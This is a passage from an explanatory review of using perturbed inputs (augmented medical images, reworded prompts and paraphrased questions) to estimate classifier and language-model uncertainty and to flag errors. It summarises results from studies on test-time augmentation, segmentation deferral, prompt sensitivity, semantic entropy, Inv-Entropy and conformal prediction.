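| Colorectal tissue | ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 55.4% |
| Blood cells | Small network | 94.5% | 79.8% |
| Blood cells | ResNet-18 | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| Skin lesions | Small network | 75.7% | 73.2% |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 | 74.2% | 75.8% |

Averaging lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, all except the ResNet-18 on skin lesions. That network's calibration also improved the most, with its ECE falling from 0.196 to 0.039. On blood cells, the small network's ECE rose from 0.011 to 0.136. Averaging tends to lower confidence, which probably helped the ResNet-18 because it was overconfident and hurt the small network because it was not.

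Replacing the original with a single altered copy lowered performance by up to 43 percentage points, and adding more copies recovered only part of the loss. Averaging many copies would have removed most of any random variation, so the copies must have pushed the outputs consistently in the wrong direction.

Medeiros mainly blames batch normalization, a step in both convolutional networks that rescales values using averages recorded on unaltered training images. If a value averaged 2 on those images but averages 3 on altered copies, the network subtracts 2 instead of 3, and the next layer gets numbers that are 1 too high on average.

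The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Recomputing the averages on altered images, with the original included among 10 copies, cut the ResNet-18's loss on blood cells from 7.2 points to 1.3 but made results worse on colorectal tissue. The logistic regression has no batch normalization and still lost 7.7 points on blood cells. The small image size probably matters too, because a 15-degree rotation moves the edge of a 28-pixel image by more than 3 pixels, much further than the 2-degree rotation in Kalita and Singh's tests.

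Changing only brightness, contrast and blur hurt performance less than flipping, rotating and cropping. With 25 copies, the ResNet-18 on blood cells scored 90.1% with brightness, contrast and blur changes, 88.1% with flips, rotations and crops, and 85.4% with both. Including the original image also helped when there were few copies, but its effect faded once ten or more copies outweighed it.

### Familiar changes that keep the label

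Medeiros did not test whether a change of label after averaging finds errors, but his accuracy figures limit how useful it could be. Averaging lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on colorectal tissue by 31.6 points, so it must have changed the prediction from right to wrong on at least 31.6% of all images. A clinic that referred every image whose label changed after averaging would refer at least 36% of the images the model had originally classified correctly. Even if it also caught every error, fewer than a third of the referred images would be errors.

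As the first section explained, a perturbation must leave the correct label unchanged. The network must also still be able to interpret the altered image. Tissue on a slide has no natural top or bottom, so flipping the image preserves the label, but the network may never have learned to handle flipped tissue. Similarly, mirroring a chest X-ray doesn't change whether it shows pneumonia, but it puts the heart on the wrong side, and a network that has rarely seen this may change its answer for reasons unrelated to the lungs. Cropping can change the correct label by producing an ordinary image that no longer contains the tumour.

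A simple check is to measure accuracy on altered copies of labelled images before using the spread of their predictions. If accuracy drops sharply, much of the spread comes from the alteration itself.

Averaging predictions over copies altered in familiar ways can help, as it did with mirrored and shifted copies on CIFAR-10. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark for retinal screening, averaging over 20 copies raised the diagnostic AUROC of a network pretrained on general photographs from 0.792 to 0.806 for diabetic retinopathy and from 0.908 to 0.922 for glaucoma. The effect depended strongly on the disease and on the pretrained network.

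### Which pixels to defer

Some medical networks perform segmentation, which means they label every pixel of an image. A network that traces the blood vessels in a retinal photograph can be right almost everywhere and still miss a thin vessel, so a doctor could check only the doubtful pixels. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared altered copies with dropout as ways to find those pixels, using 20 test photographs from the DRIVE collection.

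The copies were the original, two flips, and rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Maganti turned each output map back to its original orientation and computed the variance of the vessel probability at every pixel. These flips and rotations move pixels without blending them, and vessels run in many directions, so the copies still look like retinas. The network had trained with flips and small rotations. For dropout, Maganti ran the network 30 times and measured the disagreement between runs using the entropy difference from the first section.

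The spread over the six versions ranked wrong pixels above right ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout. It took 0.86 seconds per photograph, while dropout took 2.65. According to Maganti, the spread ranks errors better because they are concentrated at vessel edges and thin tips, where flips and rotations also change the output, while dropout's uncertainty covers wider regions.

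The size of this advantage is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists dropout at 0.838 with the same 30 runs. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which covers four public datasets, found that dropout could match or beat the altered copies when given many more runs.

Maganti then tried three rules for turning the scores into decisions:

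1. The fixed threshold defers every pixel whose uncertainty exceeds one value, the same for all photographs.
2. The per-image threshold defers the most uncertain quarter of the pixels in each photograph.
3. The confidence-weighted rule multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by $1-c$, where $c = 2|p-0.5|$ and $p$ is the vessel probability, and defers pixels with a high product.

The third rule can treat two pixels differently even if both have an uncertainty of 0.04. The product is 0.036 for a pixel with $p = 0.55$ and 0.008 for one with $p = 0.90$, so the rule defers the first pixel sooner.

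| Uncertainty | Rule | Pixels deferred | Error rate before | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Fixed threshold | 33.4% | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Dropout | Per-image threshold | 25.0% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Dropout | Confidence-weighted | 10.9% | 6.6% | 3.4% |
| Altered copies | Fixed threshold | 13.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Altered copies | Per-image threshold | 25.0% | 6.4% | 1.3% |
| Altered copies | Confidence-weighted | 12.1% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

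In the best result, a quarter of the pixels go to a doctor and the error rate on the rest falls by 80%, so the deferred quarter contains about 85% of all the wrong pixels.

Maganti concludes that the decision rule matters as much as the uncertainty estimate. The dropout results support this, because with the same score, a rule that takes confidence into account leaves a lower error rate while deferring a third as many pixels. The results for altered copies support it less strongly, because the fixed and confidence-weighted rules perform almost equally, and the per-image rule does better partly because it defers twice as many pixels. In a separate test with 20% of the pixels deferred, the per-image and confidence-weighted rules each cut the error rate by 61%, compared with 45% for the fixed threshold.

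The dropout rows also show how much the plain probability already reveals, but Maganti did not test it alone as a score. The paper lists the single-run network at an AUROC of 0.500, the value for any score that is the same for every pixel. The distance of the probability from 0.5 would have been a fairer baseline. The study therefore shows that altered copies can guide a doctor to errors, but not that they do so better than the network's confidence.

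Temperature scaling left the ranking of the pixels unchanged and slightly worsened their calibration. It also cannot help with a thin vessel that the network confidently labels as background in all six versions. Maganti calls such confident errors the most important failure to explain to clinicians. The error rates after deferral cover only the pixels the network keeps. No doctor took part, so the study does not show how many of the deferred errors a doctor would correct.

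### One score for a whole scan

Doctors usually check a whole scan rather than scattered pixels. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (Oguz, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns the spread into one number per scan, for networks that outline the placenta in 3D ultrasound and the hippocampus, a part of the brain, in MRI. With that number, a clinic could repeat a poor ultrasound while the patient is still there.

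The researchers matched the perturbation to how each network was trained. Networks trained with flipped images were given flipped copies, while those trained on unaltered images were given 15 copies with blurred noise added to a fifth of the voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels.

For each voxel, they computed the standard deviation over the copies and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. For the networks tested with noise, they also averaged in the entropy, because the standard deviation is zero when every copy gives 0.5, even though that prediction is uncertain. They then removed the most uncertain voxels from the outlined region in nine steps and recorded the volume remaining after each step, $V_1$ to $V_9$, with $V_0$ as the full volume. The confidence score is the average of the nine ratios $V_i/V_0$ and the eight ratios $V_{i+1}/V_i$.

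With three steps instead of nine, a region that shrinks from 1,000 voxels to 900, 800 and 600 scores 0.79, while one that shrinks to 700, 400 and 100 scores 0.40. The second region shrinks faster because the outlines predicted from the altered copies differ over much more of it.

Oguz and colleagues compared this score with the volume variation coefficient, which measures only how much the total outlined volume varies between copies. The coefficient can miss a disagreement because the outlines on two copies can have the same volume but be in different places. The researchers judged outlines by Dice, which measures overlap with the expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1. For the front part of the hippocampus, the new score's correlation with Dice was between 0.76 and 0.79 in all four test rounds, while the strength of the coefficient's correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.67.

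Oguz and colleagues also flagged scans with unusually low scores, without using any expert outlines. On the placenta, the flagged scans had an average Dice 0.15 to 0.24 lower than the others, compared with a gap of 0.07 to 0.10 for the older measure. The advantage nearly disappeared with the noisy copies of the front of the hippocampus, where the gap was 0.05 to 0.08 for the newer measure and 0.05 to 0.07 for the older one. They did not compare either measure with a score computed from a single run's probabilities.

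### Finding errors at a new hospital

Ordinary confidence has mostly been hard to beat on medical images in the comparisons that include it. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* tested nine scores on six datasets, and none of the more advanced ones consistently did better than softmax confidence. Kalita and Singh cite another benchmark, on medical images that differ from the training data, in which no score was best in every setting.

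*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) directly compared confidence with altered copies. The researchers trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about findings such as an enlarged heart. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false.

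One score was the decision margin, the gap between a finding's logit and the threshold for reporting it, and another was the agreement among the outputs on altered copies. The margin separated true from false reports better in five of the six combinations of network and site, with AUROCs of 0.646 to 0.685. The exception was the convolutional network at Stanford, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.616 and the margin 0.607.

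The move also shifted where the thresholds should be. The convolutional network caught 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked scans with edema above scans without it with an AUROC above 0.82. This resembles the misplaced boundary in the two-class example. Labelled scans from the new hospital could correct the threshold. Mildly altered copies would be less useful for a missed case far below the threshold, because every copy would probably stay below it too. Missed findings did tend to lie closer to the threshold than correctly cleared ones, so the margin gave some warning.

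Chapagai and colleagues also added a measure of how strongly a network focused on the chest, with a weight learned from the NIH data. This made the convolutional network's errors harder to find in the Hanoi data because there, unlike in the NIH data, stronger focus on the chest went with correct reports. Keeping only the half of its reports with the largest margins did help in Hanoi, but 42% of those were still false, compared with 57% of all its reports.

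## Language models: reworded instructions and questions

A language model is a neural network that takes a text, the prompt, and predicts which words come next. It works as a classifier when the prompt ends with a question such as "Is this review positive?" and a program compares the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Softmax confidence and the logit margin then mean the same as for an image classifier.

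Text is harder to perturb than images because it has no counterpart to faint pixel noise. The smallest edit changes a whole character or word, and one added "not" can reverse a sentence. Researchers therefore paraphrase the question, replace the instruction with another for the same task, or reorder the solved examples that many prompts contain. A careless paraphrase, unlike a reordering, can change the correct answer, and counting changed predictions does not distinguish a change in meaning from model uncertainty.

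### Ten classification tasks

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, tested two small models of the time, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion. Each prompt contained four solved examples followed by a new case. The ten tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news by topic and deciding whether a sentence answers a question.

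They perturbed the prompts in three ways. They replaced the instruction with others that people had written for the same task, about seven per task. They edited the instruction automatically by deleting a fifth of its words at random or paraphrasing it with another model. They also shuffled the four examples. For each prediction they computed the flip rate, which they call sensitivity.

The human-written instructions caused the most flips. They sometimes differ slightly in meaning, as when "Is this product review positive?" becomes a question about whether the customer would recommend the product. A customer can like a product and still not recommend it, so some of these flips may be correct.

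### Label bias

The raw flip rates were misleadingly low because both models tended to favour one label whatever the prompt contained, and a model that answers "no" to every prompt has a flip rate of zero.

One correction is to run the prompt with a blank input, such as an empty string, and divide each label's probability on the real input by its probability on the blank one. Suppose the blank input gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.8 under each of two instructions. For one review, "yes" gets 0.40 under the first instruction and 0.15 under the second, so the label is "no" both times and the flip rate is zero. After dividing and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, "yes" gets 0.73 under the first and 0.41 under the second, so the label flips.

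Chen and colleagues also tried a second correction, which groups the model's outputs on 1,000 unlabelled examples into clusters and assigns a label to each cluster. The flip rates, averaged over the ten tasks, were:

| Model | Perturbation | Uncorrected | Blank-input correction | Clustering correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Other human instructions | 29% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT-J | Automatic edits | 12% | 16% | 33% |
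| GPT-J | Reordered examples | 18% | 23% | 32% |
| GPT-Neo | Other human instructions | 31% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-Neo | Automatic edits | 12% | 19% | 37% |
| GPT-Neo | Reordered examples | 21% | 27% | 38% |

Both corrections raise the flip rate in every row, but by very different amounts, so correcting for the bias does not give a single "true" sensitivity. The clustering may cause some of the extra flips in the last column if it groups outputs differently for different prompts.

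The most extreme case was WikiQA, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. GPT-J's labels flipped 1% of the time when the instruction changed, and 45% of the time after the clustering correction.

Like the misplaced boundary in the two-class example, label bias produces stable errors, in this case on inputs whose correct label is the one the model is biased against. The blank-input correction has the same form as the correction for class shares, since dividing a probability by a constant subtracts a constant from its logit. It needs no labelled data and no knowledge of the class shares, but it can only correct a bias that affects all inputs alike. If a model has learned that a particular film won an award it did not win, the model's output on a blank input won't show this error, and every paraphrase of the question may produce the same wrong answer.

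### Abstaining on unstable answers

After the clustering correction, predictions with a high flip rate were more often wrong. The correlation between flip rate and correctness averaged −0.39 for both models under the human-written instructions, so the flip rate accounted for about 15% of the variation in whether a prediction was right. The bias had hidden much of this relationship. On DBPedia, which involves sorting encyclopaedia entries by topic, GPT-J's correlation was −0.11 before the correction and −0.55 after it. On WikiQA it was 0.04 even after the correction, so the flip rate did not help identify errors there.

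Chen and colleagues then used the flip rate for selective prediction, with the model abstaining where the rate was high. They scored the result by the area under the F1-coverage curve, which averages F1 over all coverage levels on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed and false assignments to a class. With the human-written instructions, the flip rate beat softmax confidence by 4.1 points on GPT-J and 5.0 on GPT-Neo. With reordered examples, its lead was 3.0 points on GPT-J and 1.4 on GPT-Neo.

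The gains depend partly on the correction. When it used blank inputs instead of clustering, the human-written instructions gained 3.9 points on GPT-J but only 0.8 on GPT-Neo. Some datasets also showed losses despite the average gains. On WikiQA, where the correlation was near zero, the flip rate scored 37.7 on GPT-J, compared with 39.7 for softmax confidence.

This is still a better result for the flip rate than Kalita and Singh found on clean images, where label stability ranked errors much worse than confidence did. The difference is probably because confidence was a weaker baseline here. Image classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, while these models had seen four, and their probabilities changed a lot with the wording of the prompt. Softmax confidence did relatively better on tasks where the labels flipped less, and the flip rate did relatively better where they flipped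 more, although both trends were weak (correlations of −0.17 and 0.28).

Chen and colleagues compared the flip rate only with confidence and entropy scores. They did not test the confidence obtained by averaging the probabilities over the reworded instructions. That kind of averaging beat counting label changes on images, so it might also achieve some of the gain on text without measuring disagreement.

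### Sensitive prompts and sensitive answers

A much stronger correlation appears in Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* They tested six models on five language and reasoning tasks with up to eight styles of prompt, and altered the input sentence while keeping the instruction fixed. Their measure is

$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

where $n$ is the number of altered copies and $f_m$ is how often the most common answer occurs among the $n+1$ predictions. This differs from the flip rate when the original answer is the odd one out. If the model answers "no" on the original and "yes" on all nine copies, $s$ is only 0.1, while the flip rate is 1.

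The correlation between accuracy and $s$ was −0.88, but each data point was an average over many inputs for one model and prompt style. The correlation therefore concerns which combinations of model and prompt do well, and gives little help in finding the wrong answers within one combination. Some prompts contained the correct answer as an extreme case, which probably strengthened the correlation by adding points with high accuracy and low sensitivity. The correlation weakened to −0.55 when the models always chose the most probable next word instead of drawing at random from the likely ones.

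The ranking can also be wrong for two reasonable prompts. Asking models to reason step by step raised average accuracy from 71% to 73% but also raised sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.27. The alterations replace parts of the sentence and can change its correct label, so a different prediction is sometimes right.

### Answers without a list of classes

Most people use language models to get free-text answers. The idea of a decision boundary does not apply directly to these answers because they have no fixed list of classes. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so counting every changed string as a changed answer would make almost every long answer look unstable.

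Lu and colleagues avoided the problem by using arithmetic questions, whose answers are numbers. The more general solution is to group answers by meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar did this in 2023 to compute a score called semantic entropy. They put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other, and used a second language model to judge entailment. The score is the entropy of the group sizes.

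Suppose a model answers a question about a city ten times, and six answers mean "Paris", three mean "Lyon" and one means "Marseille". The entropy over meanings is 0.90. If all ten answers were worded differently, the entropy over strings would be 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers, even if all ten meant Paris. Grouping by meaning makes up for the missing class list by forming classes from the answers. The second model can wrongly merge or split these groups.

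### Thirteen models and checked paraphrases

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often newer models change their answers when questions are paraphrased. The 13 models ranged from Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, and did not include the strongest models of 2026. The models always chose the most probable next word, so none of the variation came from random sampling.

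Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases unusually carefully. A model wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. A language model then checked that each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and another checked that the question and paraphrase entailed each other. People judged about 1,250 pairs and found that the two questions matched in 92% to 98% of them. A few flawed pairs remain, and because each question has several paraphrases, the share of questions with at least one flawed paraphrase may be higher than the share of flawed pairs.

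They graded each answer and then compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade over all wordings. They also counted the questions whose wordings received conflicting grades. These are some of the results, on hard factual questions (SimpleQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K):

| Model and questions | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority grade | Original and majority differ | Conflicting grades |
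|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | 92.4% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 60.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

In the last row, accuracy is the same in both columns even though 23% of the questions changed grade, because the gains and losses cancelled out. The smallest models had the highest rates of changed grades (23%) and conflicting grades (47%). Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning first were more consistent, but neither group was fully consistent.

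The factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so a changed grade could mean a move between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B's grade changed on 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions, but it was right on only 1.1% in the original wording and 0.6% by majority. Nearly all its changes must therefore have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Faghih and colleagues did not test whether the unstable answers were the wrong ones, but their figures limit how accurate one simple rule could be. If a system sent every GSM8K question with any conflict to a person, it would send 15.1% of the questions for GPT-4.1, although only 6.0% of the model's original answers were wrong. At least 60% of the original answers to those questions would therefore be right. The rule could still be useful, since up to 40% of them might be wrong, compared with 6% overall.

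Their grades can also miss instability that a detector would pick up. A model that gives a different wrong year for each wording of a question receives "incorrect" every time, so it counts as consistent. A detector that compares the answers with one another would detect the disagreement without needing the correct one.

They also had models write several versions of a question before answering it. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, but mostly because the models declined to answer less often. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% correct and 39.5% incorrect to 12.3% correct and 68.2% incorrect. Among the questions it answered, the share it got right fell from 19% to 15%.

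The required answer format also affects how unstable a model appears. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single word to each of 900 questions and limited answers to one token, roughly one word or number. An irrelevant word such as "banana" or "purple" lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 59% to 46%, and that of GPT-5-nano from 65% to 60%. A polite word left Gemini's accuracy about the same and lowered GPT-5-nano's by one point. When the models could answer at length, the effects shrank and were mostly no longer significant. As with the altered medical images, the alteration may therefore cause part of the spread.

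### Why rewording should reveal errors, and when it does not

Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, give a mathematical argument for perturbing the input. Let $f^*$ be the true function and $\hat f$ the model's approximation, both of which turn a list of numbers into one number. Change the input $x_0$ by small random amounts of size $\sigma$, but only in directions that leave $f^*$ unchanged, as a paraphrase should. For small $\sigma$,

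$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x')\big] \approx \lVert\nabla \hat f(x_0)\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of $\hat f$ and $f^*$. If the model responds to the same features of the input as the true function does, the angle is zero and the output stays still. If it also responds to something irrelevant, the output moves.

Suppose the true function is $f^* = x_1$, so that $x_2$ is irrelevant, and the model is $\hat f = x_1 + 0.5x_2$. The squared length of the model's gradient is 1.25 and $\sin^2\theta$ is 0.2, so the right-hand side is 0.25. Adding noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x_2$ changes the output with a standard deviation of $0.5\sigma$, or a variance of $0.25\sigma^2$.

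A second model, $\hat f = x_1 + 5$, has exactly the right gradient, and its output does not move under these changes, but it is wrong by 5 everywhere. It is the simplest form of a stable error. The first model is exactly right wherever $x_2 = 0$ but still shows the same spread there. The formula thus measures whether a model depends on the right inputs, which is related to whether its predictions are right but is not the same.

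In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, a company paper promoting a model-compression method, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) asked a small Qwen-3 model to name the largest planet, using ten different phrasings. Its answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, and none appeared more than twice. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters, it answered that the largest planet is the sun for six of the ten phrasings. Judged only by how often its answers agree, the compressed model looks three times as reliable, even though its most common answer is wrong.

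### Inv-Entropy

For real language models, Song and colleagues replace the variance with a score over meanings:

1. Write nine paraphrases of the question and collect an answer to each of the ten versions.
2. Rate every pair of questions, and every pair of answers, for similarity in meaning.
3. Imagine a walk that starts at one version, steps to a version with a similar answer, and from there steps to a version with similar wording. Similar versions are more likely destinations.
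4. Compute the probability $p_i$ that the walk starting at version $i$ ends back at $i$.
5. The score is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

A higher score means more uncertainty. Suppose each question has similarity 1 to itself and 0.8 to each of the other nine. If all ten answers are the same, the first step is equally likely to go to any of the ten questions, every $p_i$ is 0.1, and the score is 2.30. If all ten answers are unrelated, the first step always stays at the same question. The second step stays there with probability $1/(1 + 9 \times 0.8)$, so every $p_i$ is 0.122 and the score rises to 2.57.

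This works only if the paraphrases differ from one another. If all ten questions were rated identical, every $p_i$ would be 0.1 and the score would be 2.30 whatever the answers were. Consistent with this, in the paper, a procedure that mixes and edits sentences to make the versions more varied gave higher AUROCs than plain paraphrasing.

The full method also collects several answers to each version and averages the score over random selections of them. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and plain paraphrases, the AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones were:

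| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inv-Entropy | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |
| Inv-Entropy, one answer per version | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.659 | 0.604 | 0.677 |
| DegMat | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| LUQ | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |

The last three scores measure disagreement among sampled answers without rewording the question. Inv-Entropy has the highest figure in every column, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.05, so its leads on SciQ and GSM8K could be due to chance. Its lead on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, is large. However, the MMLU figure in the second row, 0.604, is below those of both DegMat and LUQ, which suggests that the lead depends on the repeated answers to each version and not on the rewording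 alone.

The comparison leaves out the model's own token probabilities, the direct equivalent of softmax confidence. It includes a method that asks the model whether its answer is true, but that method did worse than Inv-Entropy throughout.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Many methods for detecting wrong answers sample several answers to the same prompt, choosing words at random according to the model's probabilities, and measure how often the answers agree. This is not a perturbation, because the input never changes. If a model gives the one-word answer "Paris" a probability of 0.7, about 70% of sampled answers will be "Paris". Ten samples estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.14, although the model computes it exactly in a single run. For one-word answers, agreement therefore cannot contain more information than the logits. Rewording the question produces new logits,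 which might contain additional information.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested how much sampling adds in practice. Their score needs a single run and uses the probabilities at the first meaningful token of the answer, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They keep the 100 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

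where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. The score is 1 if all the probability is on one token, 0.85 if two tokens have half each, and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

They compared it with agreement over ten sampled answers on 1,000 questions from each of two collections, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones:

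| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence identified wrong answers significantly better than agreement in meaning in three of the six combinations of model and collection, and about equally well in the others. It requires about one eleventh as much text generation, since agreement needs the original answer and ten more. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by 0.021 on average, so agreement added a little information. This is possible when answers have several words, because a model's confidence can be high for the first word and low for the next.

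These questions all have short factual answers, and Gabriel and Wang do not claim that the result extends to long texts or larger models. The score also misses wrong answers that begin with a high-probability token, which paraphrasing might expose. But Gabriel and Wang did not test paraphrases, and Song and colleagues did not test token probabilities, so the two papers leave open whether rewording detects language models' wrong answers better than ordinary confidence does.

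### Paraphrases that remove the doubt

Even a fluent paraphrase that looks accurate can spoil the measurement. For example, the question "When did the team win the championship?" doesn't specify the team. A language model has to interpret the question to paraphrase it, and may settle on one team. If every paraphrase names that team, the answers agree and the flip rate is zero, although the user may have meant a different team.

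Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, tested this by trying to detect ambiguous questions from disagreement among the answers. They made small edits to each question without interpreting it. Some edits follow fixed rules, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym, changing "Who's" to "Who is", or adding "Hey so" at the start. Others replace only the words that most affect the model's output.

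When a small vision-language model answered questions about photographs, the targeted edits detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.708. Free paraphrasing by a language model reached 0.637, about the same as the 0.644 from sampling answers to the unaltered question. Paraphrasing also lowered the measured uncertainty on ambiguous questions below its level without perturbation, as one would expect if the paraphrases had removed the ambiguity.

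Fixed rules did better still, at 0.755. When a language model carried out the same rules, the figure dropped to 0.715, and the drop on the three other sets of questions was 0.013 to 0.025. A tight instruction therefore limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The entailment check that Faghih and colleagues used should also catch some of these paraphrases, because a question about a named team differs in meaning from one about an unnamed team.

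These figures measure how well the rules detect ambiguous questions, not wrong answers. With a larger model, the rules caught 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. Of the clear questions flagged, 22 asked the model to count things in the picture. The answers probably varied because the model could not count reliably, so these false alarms for ambiguity might have been correct warnings of errors. Of the 164 ambiguous questions the rules missed, 69 had unclear references and produced at most two different answers, because the model kept choosing the same object.

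### Averaging over the paraphrases

Paraphrases can also make a model's confidence more stable. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to multiple-choice questions, where the system returns a set of options designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. A small network, trained on labelled questions, uses the language model's internal values to give each option a probability $p$. The option's score is $1-p$, and the set contains every option whose score is below a threshold.

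If an option has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 under three paraphrases, its average score is 0.3 and its worst score is 0.6. Averaging treats the paraphrases as repeated measurements of one quantity, while the worst score is sensitive to disagreement between them.

On seven question datasets, the method returned sets up to two to four times smaller than those from the language model's raw probabilities. Most of that reduction came from the small trained network. The paraphrases mainly kept the sets from changing when someone reworded the question.

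The guaranteed rate can fail if users phrase their questions differently from the ones used to set the threshold. Xin and colleagues prove that it still holds for reworded questions if paraphrasing a paraphrase produces the same wordings, with the same frequencies, as paraphrasing the original. A paraphraser breaks this condition if it drifts further from the question each time or resolves an ambiguity on the first pass.
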